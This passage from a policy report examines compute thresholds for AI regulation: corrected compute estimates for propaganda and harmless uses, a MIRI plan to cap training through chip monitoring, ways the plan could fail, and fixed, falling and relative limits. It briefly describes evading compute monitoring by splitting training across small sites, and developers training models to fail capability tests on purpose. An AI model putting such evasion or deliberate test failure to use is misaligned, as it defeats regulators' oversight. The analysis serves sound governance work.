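| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Puri writes that each of these takes more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, but by his own settings this is false for the two smallest. His smallest version of the Brexit campaign has 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each, written by a model with 2 billion weights. That takes 10^16 FLOP by the rule of 2 FLOP per weight per token. Puri also counts only 800,000 tokens of email, but a thousand employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each receive 10 million. With the correct total, the email filter would need about as much compute as the smallest propaganda campaign.

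His practical conclusion still holds after these corrections, because harmful and harmless uses overlap in how much compute they need. A limit low enough to stop the propaganda campaign would also stop the protein study, and a self-driving car uses as much compute in an afternoon as a small botnet needs for the whole campaign. A regulator who could see only the number of operations couldn't tell the harmful uses from the harmless ones.

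Export controls have the same problem. If a government restricted every chip that could run one of these campaigns, it would have to restrict ordinary desktop computers, which would mostly harm hospitals, universities and businesses.

### What would make limits on training unworkable

Some researchers want governments to be able to stop dangerous training, which requires much more than reports from a few companies. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, describes a plan in which governments ban training above a set amount of compute. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. People could still run existing models. Countries would inspect one another to check for cheating.

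Barnett says such a limit works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored groups of chips and any model that someone can train below the limit is harmless. He lists 15 developments that could make the plan fail and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | People get around chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |
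| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train across many small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep improving; new kinds of AI or more inference make up for training compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases an AI that can survive on its own |

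The ratings differ because a government can change its mind about inspections and, with enough effort, find some hidden chips, but it can't make researchers forget a better training method. It also can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model, which is why Barnett thinks preventing the training of a dangerous model is far easier than controlling its use afterward.

Training across many sites threatens the first condition even if methods stop improving. A developer could split one large training run across dozens of groups of chips, each small enough to avoid monitoring. Governments could monitor smaller groups or ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, but both measures would be more intrusive, and a skilled developer might still evade them.

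The tools for this kind of monitoring are not ready. Ansari reports that software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become common. In that time, the cost of training a model to a given capability could fall by several orders of magnitude.

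Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody will know exactly when it becomes too late. He recommends chips that report their location, renting chips to small users through the cloud instead of selling them, and keeping chip production concentrated in a few places. He considers the burden of these measures fairly small, and they would let governments decide later whether to restrict training. Restricting research would be much more burdensome, since the discoveries it would hold back also make useful AI cheaper. Given the uncertainty he describes, governments might also restrict research for a danger that never arrives.

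### Fixed, falling and relative limits

A fixed compute limit becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. More developers cross it as they spend more. In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that 81 will exceed it by the end of 2028 and that 165 will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Methods also improve, so each year a developer can build a more capable model without crossing the limit.

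The alternatives are to lower the limit as methods improve, or to raise it as the largest training runs grow. The table starts with an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today and assumes that the compute it needs falls tenfold a year. The relative limit is a tenth of the largest run, which starts at Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year.

| Type of limit | Today | In three years | What it assumes |
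|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | The same amount of compute stays about equally risky |
| Falling | 10^26 | 10^23 | The same ability stays equally dangerous, however many people have it |
| Relative | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^27 | The largest models bring the new dangers, and society can cope with older ones |

After three years, the falling and relative limits are more than four orders of magnitude apart. A falling limit suits threshold harms because an ability that can cause a pandemic is just as dangerous when it takes little compute, which is why Barnett's plan needs one. But if the limit fell to 10^23 FLOP, the regulator would have to watch anyone who could run an eight-chip server for six months. The regulator would also need to know how fast methods improve. The right limit after three years would be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 a year, and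 about 5 × 10^20 FLOP if it fell by a factor of 60 a year.

A relative limit, which rises with the largest training runs, keeps the number of regulated companies small, as many critics of these laws want. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized a draft federal bill that set its limit at 10^25 FLOP and that he said Anthropic had written. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A relative limit would avoid this, but it would also exempt models with abilities that had alarmed regulators three years earlier, which is safe only if defenders have used the time to prepare.

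California may move toward a relative limit. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend how to keep the definition of a frontier model aimed at models "at the frontier", starting by January 1, 2027 and repeating each year. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The department can only advise the legislature. The EU can also update its limit, but Ansari notes that the Act has no formula for updating it, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26.

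A relative limit would work best alongside a rule based on ability. Large developers would have to test for new dangers, and once they found one, anyone releasing a model would have to check for it, however little compute the training took. Puri favors testing abilities but warns that tests go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could deliberately train a model to fail them. Small developers would also need affordable tests, so a regulator could publish a short, cheap test for each known danger and require a full evaluation only of models that scored well on it.
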